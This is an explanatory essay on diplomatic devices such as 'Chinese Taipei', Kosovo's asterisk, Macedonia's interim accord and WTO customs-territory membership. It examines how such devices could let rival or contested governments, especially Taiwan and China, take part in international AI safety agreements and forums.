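# Diplomatic formulas that let rival and contested jurisdictions join AI safety agreements

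## Why some governments cannot simply be invited

In an AI safety agreement, governments or public bodies acting for them commit to reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They may agree to test models by common methods, share their findings, or warn one another when a system does harm. Most such agreements came after the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and their organisers have mostly invited states. Governments disagree, however, about which territories are states and who may speak for them, and some of the disputed territories matter a great deal to AI. Diplomats faced the same problem earlier in trade, health, fisheries and nuclear inspection. They worked around it with chosen names, special classes of membership, observer seats and non-binding texts, without settling the underlying dispute.

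China and Taiwan are both missing from parts of international AI safety efforts, for different reasons. China sent a delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology to the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration. A year later the US Commerce Department convened a network of public institutes that test AI models. China was not among the network's ten initial members, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Taiwan neither signed the declaration nor joined the network.

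On technical grounds, Taiwan's absence is the stranger of the two. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated in 2024 that Taiwan held 69 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (those below 10 nanometres) in 2022, and projected a fall to 47 percent by 2032 as new factories open elsewhere. These chips include the processors that train large AI models, so any agreement to track or limit that hardware would have to work in Taiwanese factories. At a trade show in September 2026, Taiwan's government presented the island as a reliable supplier for AI and offered to share the benefits with like-minded partners, as reported in AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

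### Recognition, and the fear of implying it

Recognition is a government's formal acceptance that another entity is a state, or that a particular government represents that state. A dispute can be about one of these questions and not the other. When Britain recognised the People's Republic of China in January 1950, it was choosing between two governments that both claimed to represent China. The dispute over Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008, is about whether it is a state. More than a hundred governments accept that it is, while Serbia, Russia, China and five members of the European Union do not.

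The usual legal starting point is the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which says a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Most international lawyers hold that an entity with these attributes is a state whether or not others recognise it. The last criterion causes much of the concern about how to seat disputed governments at conferences, because such a government can cite each conference it attends under a state's name, and each treaty it signs, as evidence that it has this capacity.

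Attending a meeting with a government is still far from recognising it. Article 7 of the same convention allows recognition to be tacit, but only through an act that implies an intention to recognise. The UN Secretariat applied this principle in March 1950, when members disagreed about which Chinese government should hold China's seat. In a legal memorandum, it found an unbroken practice among members that a government could vote to accept the representative of another government without implying recognition. Several Arab states have belonged to the UN alongside Israel for decades without recognising it. Likewise, a state that joins a multilateral treaty takes on duties under it, but its signature is not evidence that it recognises every other signatory.

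Bilateral dealings are more likely to imply recognition than multilateral ones. Lawyers generally treat opening diplomatic relations as recognition, and often signing a general bilateral treaty too, because it is hard to explain why a government would do either without intending to recognize the other.

Dealing with a contested government can bring political retaliation even without legal recognition. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its English name, where most governments insist on "Taipei". Lithuania did not recognise Taiwan as a state, but Beijing downgraded diplomatic relations, and Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would no longer clear their goods. The host of an AI summit that invites Taiwan has to expect something similar, starting with China's absence, and a legal opinion that the invitation is not tacit recognition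 will not prevent it.

### Rivals and contested jurisdictions

Two different obstacles keep governments out of AI safety agreements, and a remedy for one does little for the other.

Rivals recognise each other but distrust each other and disagree over what each would gain from the other's presence. The United States and China have exchanged ambassadors since 1979, and American officials accept the word "China" on a nameplate. Asia Times (2026) described the tensions before the two governments' September 2026 talks. Washington had banned exports of high-end Nvidia processors to China since October 2022, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding evidence that Chinese models had drawn on American ones. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, expected the talks to produce at most a few toothless clauses on risk. Rivals need formulas that limit what each must disclose and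 make it possible to check the other's promises.

A contested jurisdiction is a territory with its own working government whose statehood, or whose right to represent itself, other governments dispute. Governments that cannot recognise it may still treat it as a trusted partner. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taiwan endorsed the initiative's principles in a separate joint statement. American officials wanted Taiwan's chip industry in the arrangement, and the separate statement let them include it without listing Taipei as a signatory. Including a contested jurisdiction requires arrangements for its name, its signature block and the rank of its officials.

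The remedies overlap little. A neutral name would not have brought China into the evaluation network, since nobody disputed China's name. DigiChina found the reason for China's absence unclear. Beijing may have been slow to set up an institute, or the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners. A strict confidentiality rule would not get Taiwan a seat.

Some pairs of governments neither recognise nor trust each other, as with Beijing and Taipei, or East and West Germany until their treaty of 1972. Other disputes are narrower. Greece accepted that its northern neighbour was a state but for decades rejected the name "Macedonia", until the two agreed on "North Macedonia" in 2018. More than 150 governments recognise Palestine, but the United States does not. At the UN, Palestine is an observer, which may attend and speak but not vote.

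### Resolution 2758 and its rival readings

For Taiwan, the argument depends on one short text, UN General Assembly Resolution 2758. The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN in 1945. Its government lost the civil war on the mainland in 1949 and moved to Taipei, but kept China's seat until 1971. On 25 October that year, the General Assembly passed the resolution by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The text, which does not contain the word "Taiwan", restored the rights of the People's Republic of China, accepted its government's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations", and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the leader in Taipei, from the UN and all related organisations.

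Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. In its view, the Assembly permanently settled who represents the whole country, Taiwan included, and left no second seat to dispute. China's 2022 white paper on Taiwan makes this case and cites UN legal opinions that treat Taiwan as a province of China with no separate status. Chinese officials also note that a US-backed plan to seat both governments lapsed when the resolution passed. Beijing concludes that Taiwan may take part in international bodies only on terms Beijing accepts.

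Taipei holds that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state and that neither it nor the People's Republic is subordinate to the other. Its foreign ministry reads the resolution as a decision about who holds China's seat, and says the text neither makes Taiwan part of the People's Republic nor entitles Beijing to represent Taiwan's people.

The United States shares Taiwan's view of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 but does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Mark Lambert, then a senior State Department official for China and Taiwan, argued in 2024 that the resolution does not endorse Beijing's one-China principle or preclude Taiwan's meaningful participation in the UN system. Since 1979 the United States has recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, and it "acknowledges", without endorsing, the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China. It supports Taiwan's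 membership only in bodies that do not require statehood.

Taipei and Washington have the better case on the wording of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758, because it decided a question of credentials and did not mention territory. But the UN Secretariat now follows Beijing's reading, and most member states either share it or see no benefit in contesting it, so Taiwan would not find the votes even if every lawyer took its side. The resolution covers only the UN and related organisations, and has no force over a trade body outside the UN system or an agreement between laboratories.

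### Who may enter the AI forums

Five forums matter most here:

- the AI summits that began at Bletchley, whose declarations governments endorse without legal duty;
- the evaluation network, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science;
- the US–China incident channel, a line for reporting dangerous AI events that Washington announced in September 2026;
- the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026;
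- the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and which has its headquarters in Shanghai.

The Global Dialogue and WAICO both present themselves as open to everyone, and both have founding texts that can be checked against the claim.

The Dialogue's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), describes a platform for non-military AI "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". It does not define "Governments" or set a rule for admission, so the organisers settled who qualified through their invitations. The Secretary-General wrote to heads of state and government, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), a circular to ITU member states and missions in Geneva. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists the others who could attend: UN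 observers, intergovernmental organisations with observer status at the UN, UN agencies, and accredited companies, universities and civil society groups. Palestine therefore qualifies as an observer. Kosovo and Taiwan, which are neither members nor observers, cannot attend as governments.

Their citizens and institutions could in principle take part as stakeholders, but the requirements were restrictive. The United Nations registration page required a nomination letter on an organisation's letterhead, and the organisers admitted nobody in a purely personal capacity. Everyone also had to upload a passport or national identity document. This could be an obstacle for Taiwanese researchers, because UN staff have in the past turned away visitors who presented Taiwanese passports.

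How much Taiwan loses by its absence is debatable. Chiang Tai-chin, who directs the Japan Center at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, worries about the expert panel that the Assembly created alongside the Dialogue. Chiang argues that if large markets adopt the UN's classification of AI risks, Taiwanese software firms will pay to meet standards that Taiwan had no part in writing, while Japan has an expert on the panel. But the panel's mandate is to issue reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out. Taiwan's absence will matter more if the second session, in New York in May 2027, leads to the "common understandings" on priorities that the co-chairs must seek from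 governments. The General Assembly may revisit the terms of both bodies during its 2027–28 session, which would be the obvious time to propose broader rules on who can join.

WAICO is a treaty organisation. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and eight more countries signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China had ratified the agreement and gave the number of founding members as 38 (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, 2026).

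Article 10 of the agreement opens membership to any state, with no further criteria, but a Council of the members must approve each application (Magliveras 2026 reviews the provisions one by one). If the Council cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of the membership. If all 37 July signatories ratified, 25 could form a quorum and 17 votes could carry a decision, assuming that admissions follow the general rule. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so a very small Council could rule on the earliest applications.

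Admission then depends on how the Council's members interpret the word "state". China would not accept Taiwan as one. Kosovo would face opposition from China, Russia and Serbia, all signatories. The Council may give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an account from a European standards office in China. A territory that the Council does not consider a state is neither. Palestine, which China recognises, would probably have an easier time.

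The Open Government Partnership, in which governments and civil society groups agree on reforms to make administration more transparent, has a third, written rule. Its *Resolution of the OGP Steering Committee on Membership, Affiliate Status, and Participation* (2023) allows any state that belongs to the UN or one of its specialised agencies to become a member "without prejudice to its international recognition status". That wording covers Kosovo, which belongs to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Other jurisdictions may take part as affiliates if they belong to a major intergovernmental organisation or forum. Taiwan meets that condition as a member of the World Trade Organization. The committee avoided judging who is a state by relying on decisions other bodies had already made.

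### Three tests for a formula

Such devices differ in what they cost and what they deliver, and three questions bring out the differences.

When a contested jurisdiction joins an agreement, it usually gives up the name it uses for itself, and the government that disputes its status gives up the power to exclude it. Formulas that require a concession from only one side tend to fail during drafting. Between rivals, each side more often has to concede information.

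Attending, speaking, voting, seeing confidential data and taking on obligations are separate powers, and a diplomatic formula may grant one without the rest. A Taiwanese university admitted to the Global Dialogue through a nomination letter could join the discussion, but it could not commit Taiwan's government or chip makers to anything.

A government that attends as a guest depends on the host for its invitation, and the host may change every year. A member with a seat under a treaty or founding memorandum is safer, though still vulnerable in practice. Taiwan has belonged to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, since 1991. It still asked Beijing for a written guarantee of equal treatment when China's turn came to host the leaders' summit in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026).

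## Names, footnotes and translations that leave a dispute open

A designation is the name a body uses to list and seat a participant, and it may differ from the name the participant uses for itself. Someone has to propose it, and the parties have to agree on which flags, anthems and titles go with it, how it is translated, and which documents and events it applies to. When negotiators left out one of these points, disputes tended to resume over it.

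### "Chinese Taipei"

The best-known designation came from sport. After 1949 the rival governments in Beijing and Taipei each objected when the International Olympic Committee (IOC) dealt with the other. As a result, Taiwan's athletes competed as "Formosa" in 1960, when they displayed a banner reading "under protest", as "Taiwan" in 1968, and as "ROC", for Republic of China, in 1972 (Chu 2024, *Taiwan in the Olympics*). Canada, which hosted the 1976 Summer Games in Montreal, had opened relations with Beijing in 1970 and refused to admit a team calling itself the Republic of China.

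Taiwan could have competed at the 1976 Montreal Olympics under the name that many of its people want today. On the eve of the Games, the IOC offered to let the team keep its flag and anthem if it competed as "Taiwan", according to the historian Catherine Lin, who worked through the foreign ministry's archives (Taipei Times, 2008). Premier Chiang Ching-kuo insisted on keeping its existing name as well, and the team withdrew. Two years later, the honorary treasurer of the international athletics federation wrote to Taiwan's athletics association that it would have widespread support as "Taiwan", but that Beijing would probably win a contest over who governed sport in all of China. Officials in Taipei still refused, arguing that their people were Chinese and that the name "Taiwan" left out Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, which their Olympic committee also covered.

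After the United States recognised Beijing in January 1979, Beijing dropped its demand that the IOC expel the Taipei committee. According to Chu, it proposed instead that the committee stay on as a local body, without the words "Republic of China" or "Taiwan" and without state symbols. The Taipei committee said it could change its name if it kept equal status.

IOC members considered both positions in Montevideo that April and settled on the names "Chinese Olympic Committee, Beijing" and "Chinese Olympic Committee, Taipei". According to a press report of the time, *N.Z. blocks China*, Beijing needed a text that placed it above Taipei, and the IOC president, Lord Killanin, knew he would have to ask members for one. A New Zealand member, Lance Cross, insisted on equal status, and the wording changed. Beijing then rejected the matching names because they implied two Chinas.

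In October the IOC's Executive Board met in Nagoya and stopped treating the two committees alike. Beijing's committee became the Chinese Olympic Committee, with the flag and anthem of the People's Republic. Taipei's became the Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee and had to adopt a new flag, emblem and anthem, subject to the board's approval. IOC members passed the resolution 62 to 17 in a postal vote in November.

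Taiwan's athletes stayed away from both 1980 Olympics, and Henry Hsu, Taiwan's IOC member, sued the IOC in a Swiss court over how it had conducted the vote. Killanin's successor, Juan Antonio Samaranch, offered a deal. If Hsu dropped the case and Taipei accepted the resolution, he would secure Taiwan's membership in the international sports federations, let Taiwan design its own flag and emblem, and see that another Taiwanese followed Hsu onto the IOC. The agreement both sides signed in Lausanne in March 1981 entitled Taiwan's committee to take part "with the same status and the same rights" as any other, according to Canadian Sport History's May 1981 report *Taiwan back in Olympics*.

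Because Beijing did not sign at Lausanne, it could go on regarding the Taipei committee as a local branch of its own, while Taipei pointed to a contract that gave it equal rights. The name "Chinese Taipei" allows both readings. Accounts differ on who devised it. A Chinese delegate, He Zhenliang, had suggested "Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee" at Montevideo as the name for a local organisation. Lin credits Taiwan's government, which preferred the phrase to "Taiwan" because the Republic of China still claimed the mainland and a capital city's name sets no territorial boundary.

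The IOC enforced the ban on symbols strictly. When members of Taiwan's team wore the Republic of China's flag on their helmets at the 1988 Winter Games in Calgary, the IOC threatened to disqualify them and suspend their committee, according to Taipei Times' *April 17 to April 23* (2023). Later that year a greeter at Seoul airport held up a sign reading "Republic of China delegation", and Beijing complained to the IOC. South Korea still had diplomatic relations with Taipei, but as host it had to follow the Olympic rules.

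Translation caused more trouble. The French text of the Nagoya resolution had "Taipei de Chine", which suggests a city belonging to the state of China. Before the Lausanne signing, the negotiators agreed to leave out a French name, and French-speaking announcers at the Games still read out the English words. But a Chinese name was needed once events took place in China. Beijing wrote *Zhongguo Taibei*, which means "Taipei, China" because *Zhongguo* is the everyday word for the country. Taipei wrote *Zhonghua Taibei*. *Zhonghua* is an older and broader word for the Chinese nation and its culture, and it appears in the official names of both governments.

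For eight years each side used its own version at home. Then Taiwan's government decided to let athletes compete on the mainland, and the two Olympic committees met in Hong Kong to choose one. On 6 April 1989 China accepted *Zhonghua Taibei*, and eleven days later a Taiwanese youth gymnastics team arrived in Beijing. China stood to gain from conceding because it had been inviting Taiwanese athletes since the early 1980s as part of its policy of peaceful unification, and Beijing would host the 1990 Asian Games.

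The agreement covers international sport in China but not Chinese domestic news. State media used *Zhongguo Taibei* in 93 percent of their domestic mentions during the Tokyo Olympics in 2021. At the opening of the 2022 Beijing Winter Games, the stadium announcer introduced the team by the agreed name, while the state television commentator used *Zhongguo Taibei*.

Beijing also limits where the English phrase may appear. The 2017 style guide of Xinhua, the state news agency, allows "Chinese Taipei" for international organisations and prescribes "Taiwan, China" or "Taipei, China" elsewhere. Both alternatives, like the UN's term "Taiwan, Province of China", present Taiwan as part of China and so don't leave the dispute open. The International Organization for Standardization copies the UN term into its list of country codes, which many websites use for their drop-down menus. Taiwan's government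 sued the organisation in Switzerland in 2007, and three years later the Federal Supreme Court dismissed the case as a political question by three votes to two.

"Chinese Taipei" has lasted because each side could defend it at home, the IOC could punish a breach, and Taipei had consented to it. By contrast, the Asian Development Bank renamed Taiwan "Taipei,China" over its objections when China joined in 1986. Taiwan boycotted the bank's meetings for two years, then returned under protest. A file in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Relations between Hong Kong and Taiwan* (1989) records that Taipei decided to send a cabinet minister to the bank's meeting in Beijing in the same week as the Olympic settlement. The visit was the first by Taiwanese officials since 1949.

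### Macedonia: an agreement between two unnamed parties

Macedonia left Yugoslavia in 1991 and called itself the Republic of Macedonia. Greece, which has a region of the same name across the border, saw the name as a claim to its land and heritage. In April 1993 the UN admitted the new state under a provisional reference, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", until the two governments settled their difference. Its delegates sat under T, for "the". The reference bound only the UN, though many other organisations copied it. More than a hundred governments, including the United States from 2004, eventually used "Republic of Macedonia" in their dealings with Skopje.

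Greece imposed a trade embargo on its neighbour in 1994, and the following year a UN mediator, Cyrus Vance, brought the two sides to an agreement. The United Nations' *Interim Accord* (1995) names neither country. Greece is "the Party of the First Part" and its neighbour "the Party of the Second Part", and each minister signed as the representative of one of these parties. The drafters also avoided naming the neighbour's language, since Greece disputed "Macedonian". They made English the only authentic text and provided for translations into "the language" of each party.

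Greece had to recognise the state under some name, and the negotiators handled that step in letters. The Greek foreign minister wrote to Vance that Greece recognised the second party under the provisional reference, and Vance forwarded a copy to the other minister, Stevo Crvenkovski. Crvenkovski replied on paper headed "Republic of Macedonia" to acknowledge receipt, and wrote separately that his government was bound only by instruments signed on its behalf. In these papers, therefore, only the Greek side signed a text that used the provisional name.

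Under the accord, the second party stopped using the Vergina Sun, an ancient emblem that Greece claims as its heritage, on its flag, and declared that its constitution gave it no basis for territorial claims. Both governments promised not to impede the movement of people or goods between them, and reserved their positions on the name. Greece also promised not to block its neighbour's membership of international organisations, unless the organisation would call it something other than the 1993 reference. Either side could take disputes about the accord, but not about the name itself, to the International Court of Justice.

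NATO admits members by consensus. At its Bucharest summit in April 2008, Greece objected to inviting the country now called North Macedonia, and the allies made an invitation conditional on settling the name dispute. The country took Greece to the International Court of Justice. Greece argued, among other things, that the new member would call itself "Republic of Macedonia" inside the alliance. On 5 December 2011 the Court found, by fifteen votes to one, that Greece had broken its promise not to object. The promise allowed an objection only if the organisation itself would use a name other than the provisional one, and NATO would have used the provisional one. But the Court declined to order Greece not to object again, and the allies kept their condition.

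The designation held for 25 years inside the UN because the UN controlled its own nameplates and documents. It failed at NATO because the accord gave Skopje a legal promise but left Greece a veto. New leaders on both sides reached a permanent settlement at Lake Prespa in June 2018 (Ventouratou, 2019). The country became the Republic of North Macedonia for all purposes, at home and abroad, and Greece accepted "Macedonian" as the name of the language. The preamble to the *Final Agreement for the Settlement on the Name Issue* (Government of North Macedonia) still refers to the country only as the party that the UN admitted in 1993. North Macedonia joined NATO in March 2020.

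### Kosovo's asterisk

Serbia and Kosovo disagreed for years over who should represent Kosovo at meetings of Balkan governments. Kosovo wanted to attend as the Republic of Kosovo. Serbia regards Kosovo as its own province and would accept only the UN mission there. In February 2012 the European Union brokered a formula to let the meetings go ahead. Kosovo would appear as "Kosovo*", speak for itself, and sign new agreements under that designation. The EU encouraged hosts to display only their own national symbols and the EU's.

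The asterisk leads to a saving clause, a sentence or footnote stating that taking part changes no one's position on a disputed question. It begins "This designation is without prejudice to positions on status" and then refers to two texts that the rival governments read differently. Serbia relies on UN Security Council Resolution 1244 of 1999, which placed Kosovo under UN administration while reaffirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Kosovo relies on the International Court of Justice's 2010 advisory opinion, which found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law.

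Serbia became a candidate for EU membership a week after the deal, and the European Commission soon began studying an association agreement with Kosovo. Both governments therefore had a reason to accept the footnote that had little to do with its wording. Kosovo joined the Regional Cooperation Council, a forum for south-eastern Europe, in 2013, and signed the association agreement in 2015. The EU concluded the agreement in its own name, so the five member states that do not recognise Kosovo did not have to ratify it.

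The footnote applied only to regional cooperation. It brought Kosovo no closer to a UN seat, and Serbia kept campaigning against Kosovo's admission to other bodies. Kosovo fell three votes short at UNESCO in 2015 and failed to enter Interpol in 2018. Even within the region, delegations soon argued over whether a nameplate needed the footnote's full text or only the asterisk. The formula has survived these arguments, mainly because the EU, which both governments hope to join, promoted it and uses it in its own documents.

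### Reactors for North Korea

When a party's name is too sensitive to print, negotiators can sometimes describe what is being exchanged without naming the party. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for two power reactors, which the United States would arrange. South Korea would pay most of the cost and insisted on its own standard model. North Korea refused to accept a South Korean reactor because it did not recognise the government in Seoul and had long presented itself as the more advanced half of the peninsula.

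In Kuala Lumpur in June 1995, the United States and North Korea issued a joint statement that avoided calling the reactor model "Korean". It defined the model as "the advanced version of U.S.-origin design and technology currently under production". This was accurate, since South Korean engineers had developed their reactor from an American company's design, and "currently under production" referred to units being built at Ulchin, in South Korea. The statement left the choice of model to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, a consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan had set up to carry out the project. On the same day, its board named the Ulchin units as the reference plant and South Korea's state power company as the main contractor.

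The wording let North Korea tell its people that it was receiving American technology, and let Seoul tell its taxpayers that the reactors were South Korean. This worked because both descriptions were true. Work at the site began in 1997. The project stopped after October 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the consortium ended it in 2006. The wording did not contribute to the collapse.

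An AI agreement could use this method for hardware, defining the chips it covers by computing performance and manufacturing process without mentioning that many come from Taiwan. Inspections would be harder to word this way, because inspectors need permission from whoever governs the factory.

### Is the seat worth the name?

People represented under such names often find them humiliating. Chi Cheng, a Taiwanese hurdler who won a bronze medal in 1968, complained that "We are the sole IOC member banned from using our own country's name", as ABC reports. Inquirer Sports' *Olympic referendum* (2018) calls Chinese Taipei "a make-believe country". The counterargument is that Taiwan gains a great deal from the name. Its athletes had won 41 Olympic medals as Chinese Taipei by 2024, and the same designation also gave Taiwan a place in APEC and a short name in the World Trade Organization.

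Taiwan's voters chose between these arguments in November 2018, in a referendum on whether to apply to compete as "Taiwan" in all international sporting events, including the Tokyo Olympics. A campaign led by Chi had collected enough signatures to hold the vote. In July the East Asian Olympic Committee took the 2019 East Asian Youth Games away from the Taiwanese city of Taichung, and a spokesperson in Beijing called this a response to the referendum, according to Global Voices. Eight days before the vote, the IOC sent a letter refusing a name change for the third time, the Taipei Times (2018) reported.

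Taiwanese athletes were divided. An association of former Olympians warned in the Taipei Times (2018) that a unilateral name change could lead to Taiwan losing its membership. It cited the Olympic Charter, which requires the Executive Board to approve the name of every national committee. George Chang, one of the campaigners, answered that the proposal complied with both the charter and the Lausanne agreement. His argument was reasonable, since the referendum question was only about whether to apply. But the IOC had already warned that a change would put Taiwan's eligibility at risk, and voters could not be sure how it would treat an application that Beijing opposed.

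About 5.77 million people voted against changing the Olympic team's name from "Chinese Taipei" to "Taiwan" and 4.76 million for it, or 55 percent to 45 (Taipei Times, 2018). Hioe (2018), in *New Bloom*, attributed the result mainly to fear that Taiwan would lose its place at the Games. A majority therefore preferred the seat to the name "Taiwan", but this is poor evidence that they liked "Chinese Taipei", because nobody offered them "Taiwan" with the seat guaranteed.

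Drift is a more serious objection than humiliation because it makes the seat itself worth less, and it can lower a participant's status even when the name improves. Taiwan had attended the World Organisation for Animal Health as "Taipei China". In 2007 the members adopted "Chinese Taipei", which Taipei normally finds easier to accept, but they also classed Taiwan as a "non-sovereign regional member". According to Taiwan Today's *OIE downgrades 'Chinese Taipei'*, Taiwan's representatives protested that the organisation's charter contained no such category and said they would continue as a full member.

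The meaning of an agreed name can also change. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office now describes "Chinese Taipei" as a deal with the IOC to settle Taiwan's participation "under the one-China principle", according to an article on the website of Taiwan's National Immigration Agency. The agreement Taipei signed promised equal status, and Beijing was not a party to it. Organisations outside sport have also adopted the name without any agreement. The Taipei Times reported that several Taiwanese charities left the fundraising platform GlobalGiving when it announced it would replace "Taiwan" with "Chinese Taipei", a change they attributed to its wish to operate in China.

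Taiwan's Olympic committee has tried to contain the damage by holding everyone to the text of the 1981 agreement. In 2011 it urged local governments and event organisers to concede nothing beyond that text (Taipei Times, 2011). This defence works only for written promises. Samaranch's unwritten assurance that Taiwan would have an IOC member held for one successor to Hsu. That successor retired in 2020, and by 2024 nobody from Taiwan had replaced him.

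### A participant list for an AI meeting

Suppose that a government invites officials who test AI models to a two-day meeting and wants people from both Beijing and Taipei in the room. Its draft list might read:

> Participants: China; Chinese Taipei; Japan; Republic of Korea; Singapore; United States.
>
> The names in this list are without prejudice to positions on the status of any participant.

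Beijing would probably object first to the seemingly neutral saving clause borrowed from Kosovo's footnote. Serbia could accept a reference to "positions on status" because it openly disputes Kosovo's status, but Beijing holds that Taiwan's status is settled, and the clause treats it as an open question. Beijing could also object that the host had used the Olympic name in a new field without asking it. It would have fewer complaints about the heading "Participants", which avoids the question of statehood that "Countries" or "Governments" would raise. Titles could cause trouble, however, if the list called the head of Taiwan's delegation a minister.

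Taipei would have different complaints. The draft places "Chinese Taipei" directly beneath "China", where it looks like a subdivision, while the Olympics list it under T. The draft gives no Chinese version of the name, so a translator could write *Zhongguo Taibei*. It also covers only the list, so if the registration software uses the standard country codes, badges and test reports could carry "Taiwan, Province of China" after the meeting. Nor does the draft protect Taipei's delegates from a demotion like the one Taipei faced at the animal-health organisation, which here could mean exclusion from a closed session on test results.

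A second draft could file Chinese Taipei under T, list every delegate by institution without titles, and replace the clause:

> These names apply to this meeting and all its documents, in every language. Taking part does not change any participant's position on any matter. All participants take part on the same terms.

Dropping the word "status" removes Beijing's easiest objection, but Beijing may still resist the last sentence, which gives Taipei the equal terms that Beijing denied it at Nagoya. Taipei needs that sentence more than any other and should not trade it for a better name. The Chinese version of the name is still unsettled. The host could print *Zhonghua Taibei* and cite the 1989 settlement, or follow the Olympic negotiators' answer to "Taipei de Chine" and issue the list in English only.

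## Membership by function: customs territories and fishing entities

Choosing a name for a contested jurisdiction only helps once the jurisdiction is allowed to join. Some treaties base eligibility on who controls an activity. A territory whose authorities set its tariffs or license its fishing boats may join, whether or not other governments regard it as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and to several fisheries commissions on this basis. These treaties differ in whether another government must consent, and that difference has usually decided whether Taiwan could join.

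### Sponsorship and Article XXXIII

When the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, was signed in 1947, many territories with their own tariffs were colonies. Under Article XXVI, the power responsible for such a territory could make it a party in its own right by declaring that the territory ran its own trade policy. Britain did this for Hong Kong in April 1986, and China announced at the same time that Hong Kong would keep its seat as "Hong Kong, China" after returning to Chinese rule in 1997. This sponsorship worked because Britain and China had already agreed in 1984 who would be responsible for Hong Kong and when.

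Under Article XXXIII of GATT, a government can join without a sponsor, either for itself or for a "separate customs territory" with full autonomy in its external commerce, if two thirds of the parties approve the terms. SUNS (1990), a bulletin on trade and development, quoted the article when Taiwan applied under it on 1 January 1990. Taiwan applied as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. Qin (1992), in *GATT Membership for Taiwan*, explains that this name lists the main islands under Taipei's control. The name implied no claim to statehood or to the mainland. Because it included the smaller islands, it also met the objection that Taiwanese officials had raised to "Taiwan" as an Olympic name.

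Beijing maintained that Taiwan could enter GATT only after China, with Beijing's approval, and as a customs territory of China. But China was itself outside GATT. It had asked in 1986 to resume its place, and the parties had put that request on hold after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989. Beijing therefore had no vote on Taiwan's application and had to persuade governments that did.

### The order of entry

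The parties compromised in September 1992. SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992) summarised the understanding that the GATT Council's chairman, the Indian ambassador B. K. Zutshi, read out. He said everyone acknowledged there was only one China, citing the UN resolution of 1971. A working party would examine Taiwan's application, but the Council would adopt China's terms of entry before considering Taiwan's. Taiwan would be represented in the same way as Hong Kong and Macao, with no bearing on sovereignty.

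Taiwan benefited immediately. Its delegation attended the Council's next meeting as an observer and addressed the members, according to GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1992). But the understanding also brought a UN resolution into a trade body outside the UN, and the comparison with Hong Kong gave Beijing an argument that it used for years.

The WTO replaced GATT in 1995 and kept the rule, opening membership to any state or separate customs territory with full autonomy over its trade. A note to its founding agreement defines "country" to include such a territory, so the drafters did not have to rewrite every clause for members that might not be states. Taiwan negotiated bilaterally with 30 countries, according to its Permanent Mission to the WTO. The report of the working party on Taiwan's accession lists eleven meetings. More than two years separated the last two, in May 1999 and September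 2001. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, a study of Taiwan's membership, attributes the delay to the rule that China had to finish its accession first.

In July 2000, China tried once more to settle Taiwan's status through the wording, asking that Taiwan enter the WTO as a "Separate Customs Territory of China", according to Kong (2004) in *Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations*. Rita Hayes, the American deputy trade representative, refused. Kong, a Chinese professor of trade law, argues that Beijing gave way because it wanted to join the WTO itself and had to compromise with the members that would admit it.

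China's working party finished on 17 September 2001 and Taiwan's the next day. Ministers meeting in Doha approved China's entry on 10 November and Taiwan's on 11 November. In the hours before China's approval, Taiwanese officials were still rallying support from eight Latin American allies in case Beijing tried to block Taiwan's entry, the Taipei Times reported. Beijing could have lobbied, but it had no vote until its membership began on 11 December. Taiwan became the 144th WTO member on 1 January 2002.

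### Rights and titles

WTO rules allow a government to refuse to apply the agreement to another member, but only when one of them joins. Neither Beijing nor Taipei did so, and each therefore has the same trade obligations to the other as to every other member. Taiwan may also make proposals and bring disputes. According to WTO minutes, one negotiating group took up a paper from China and then one from the Separate Customs Territory. WTO panels ruled for Taiwan in a 2016 dispute with Canada over steel pipe and a 2023 dispute with India over technology tariffs.

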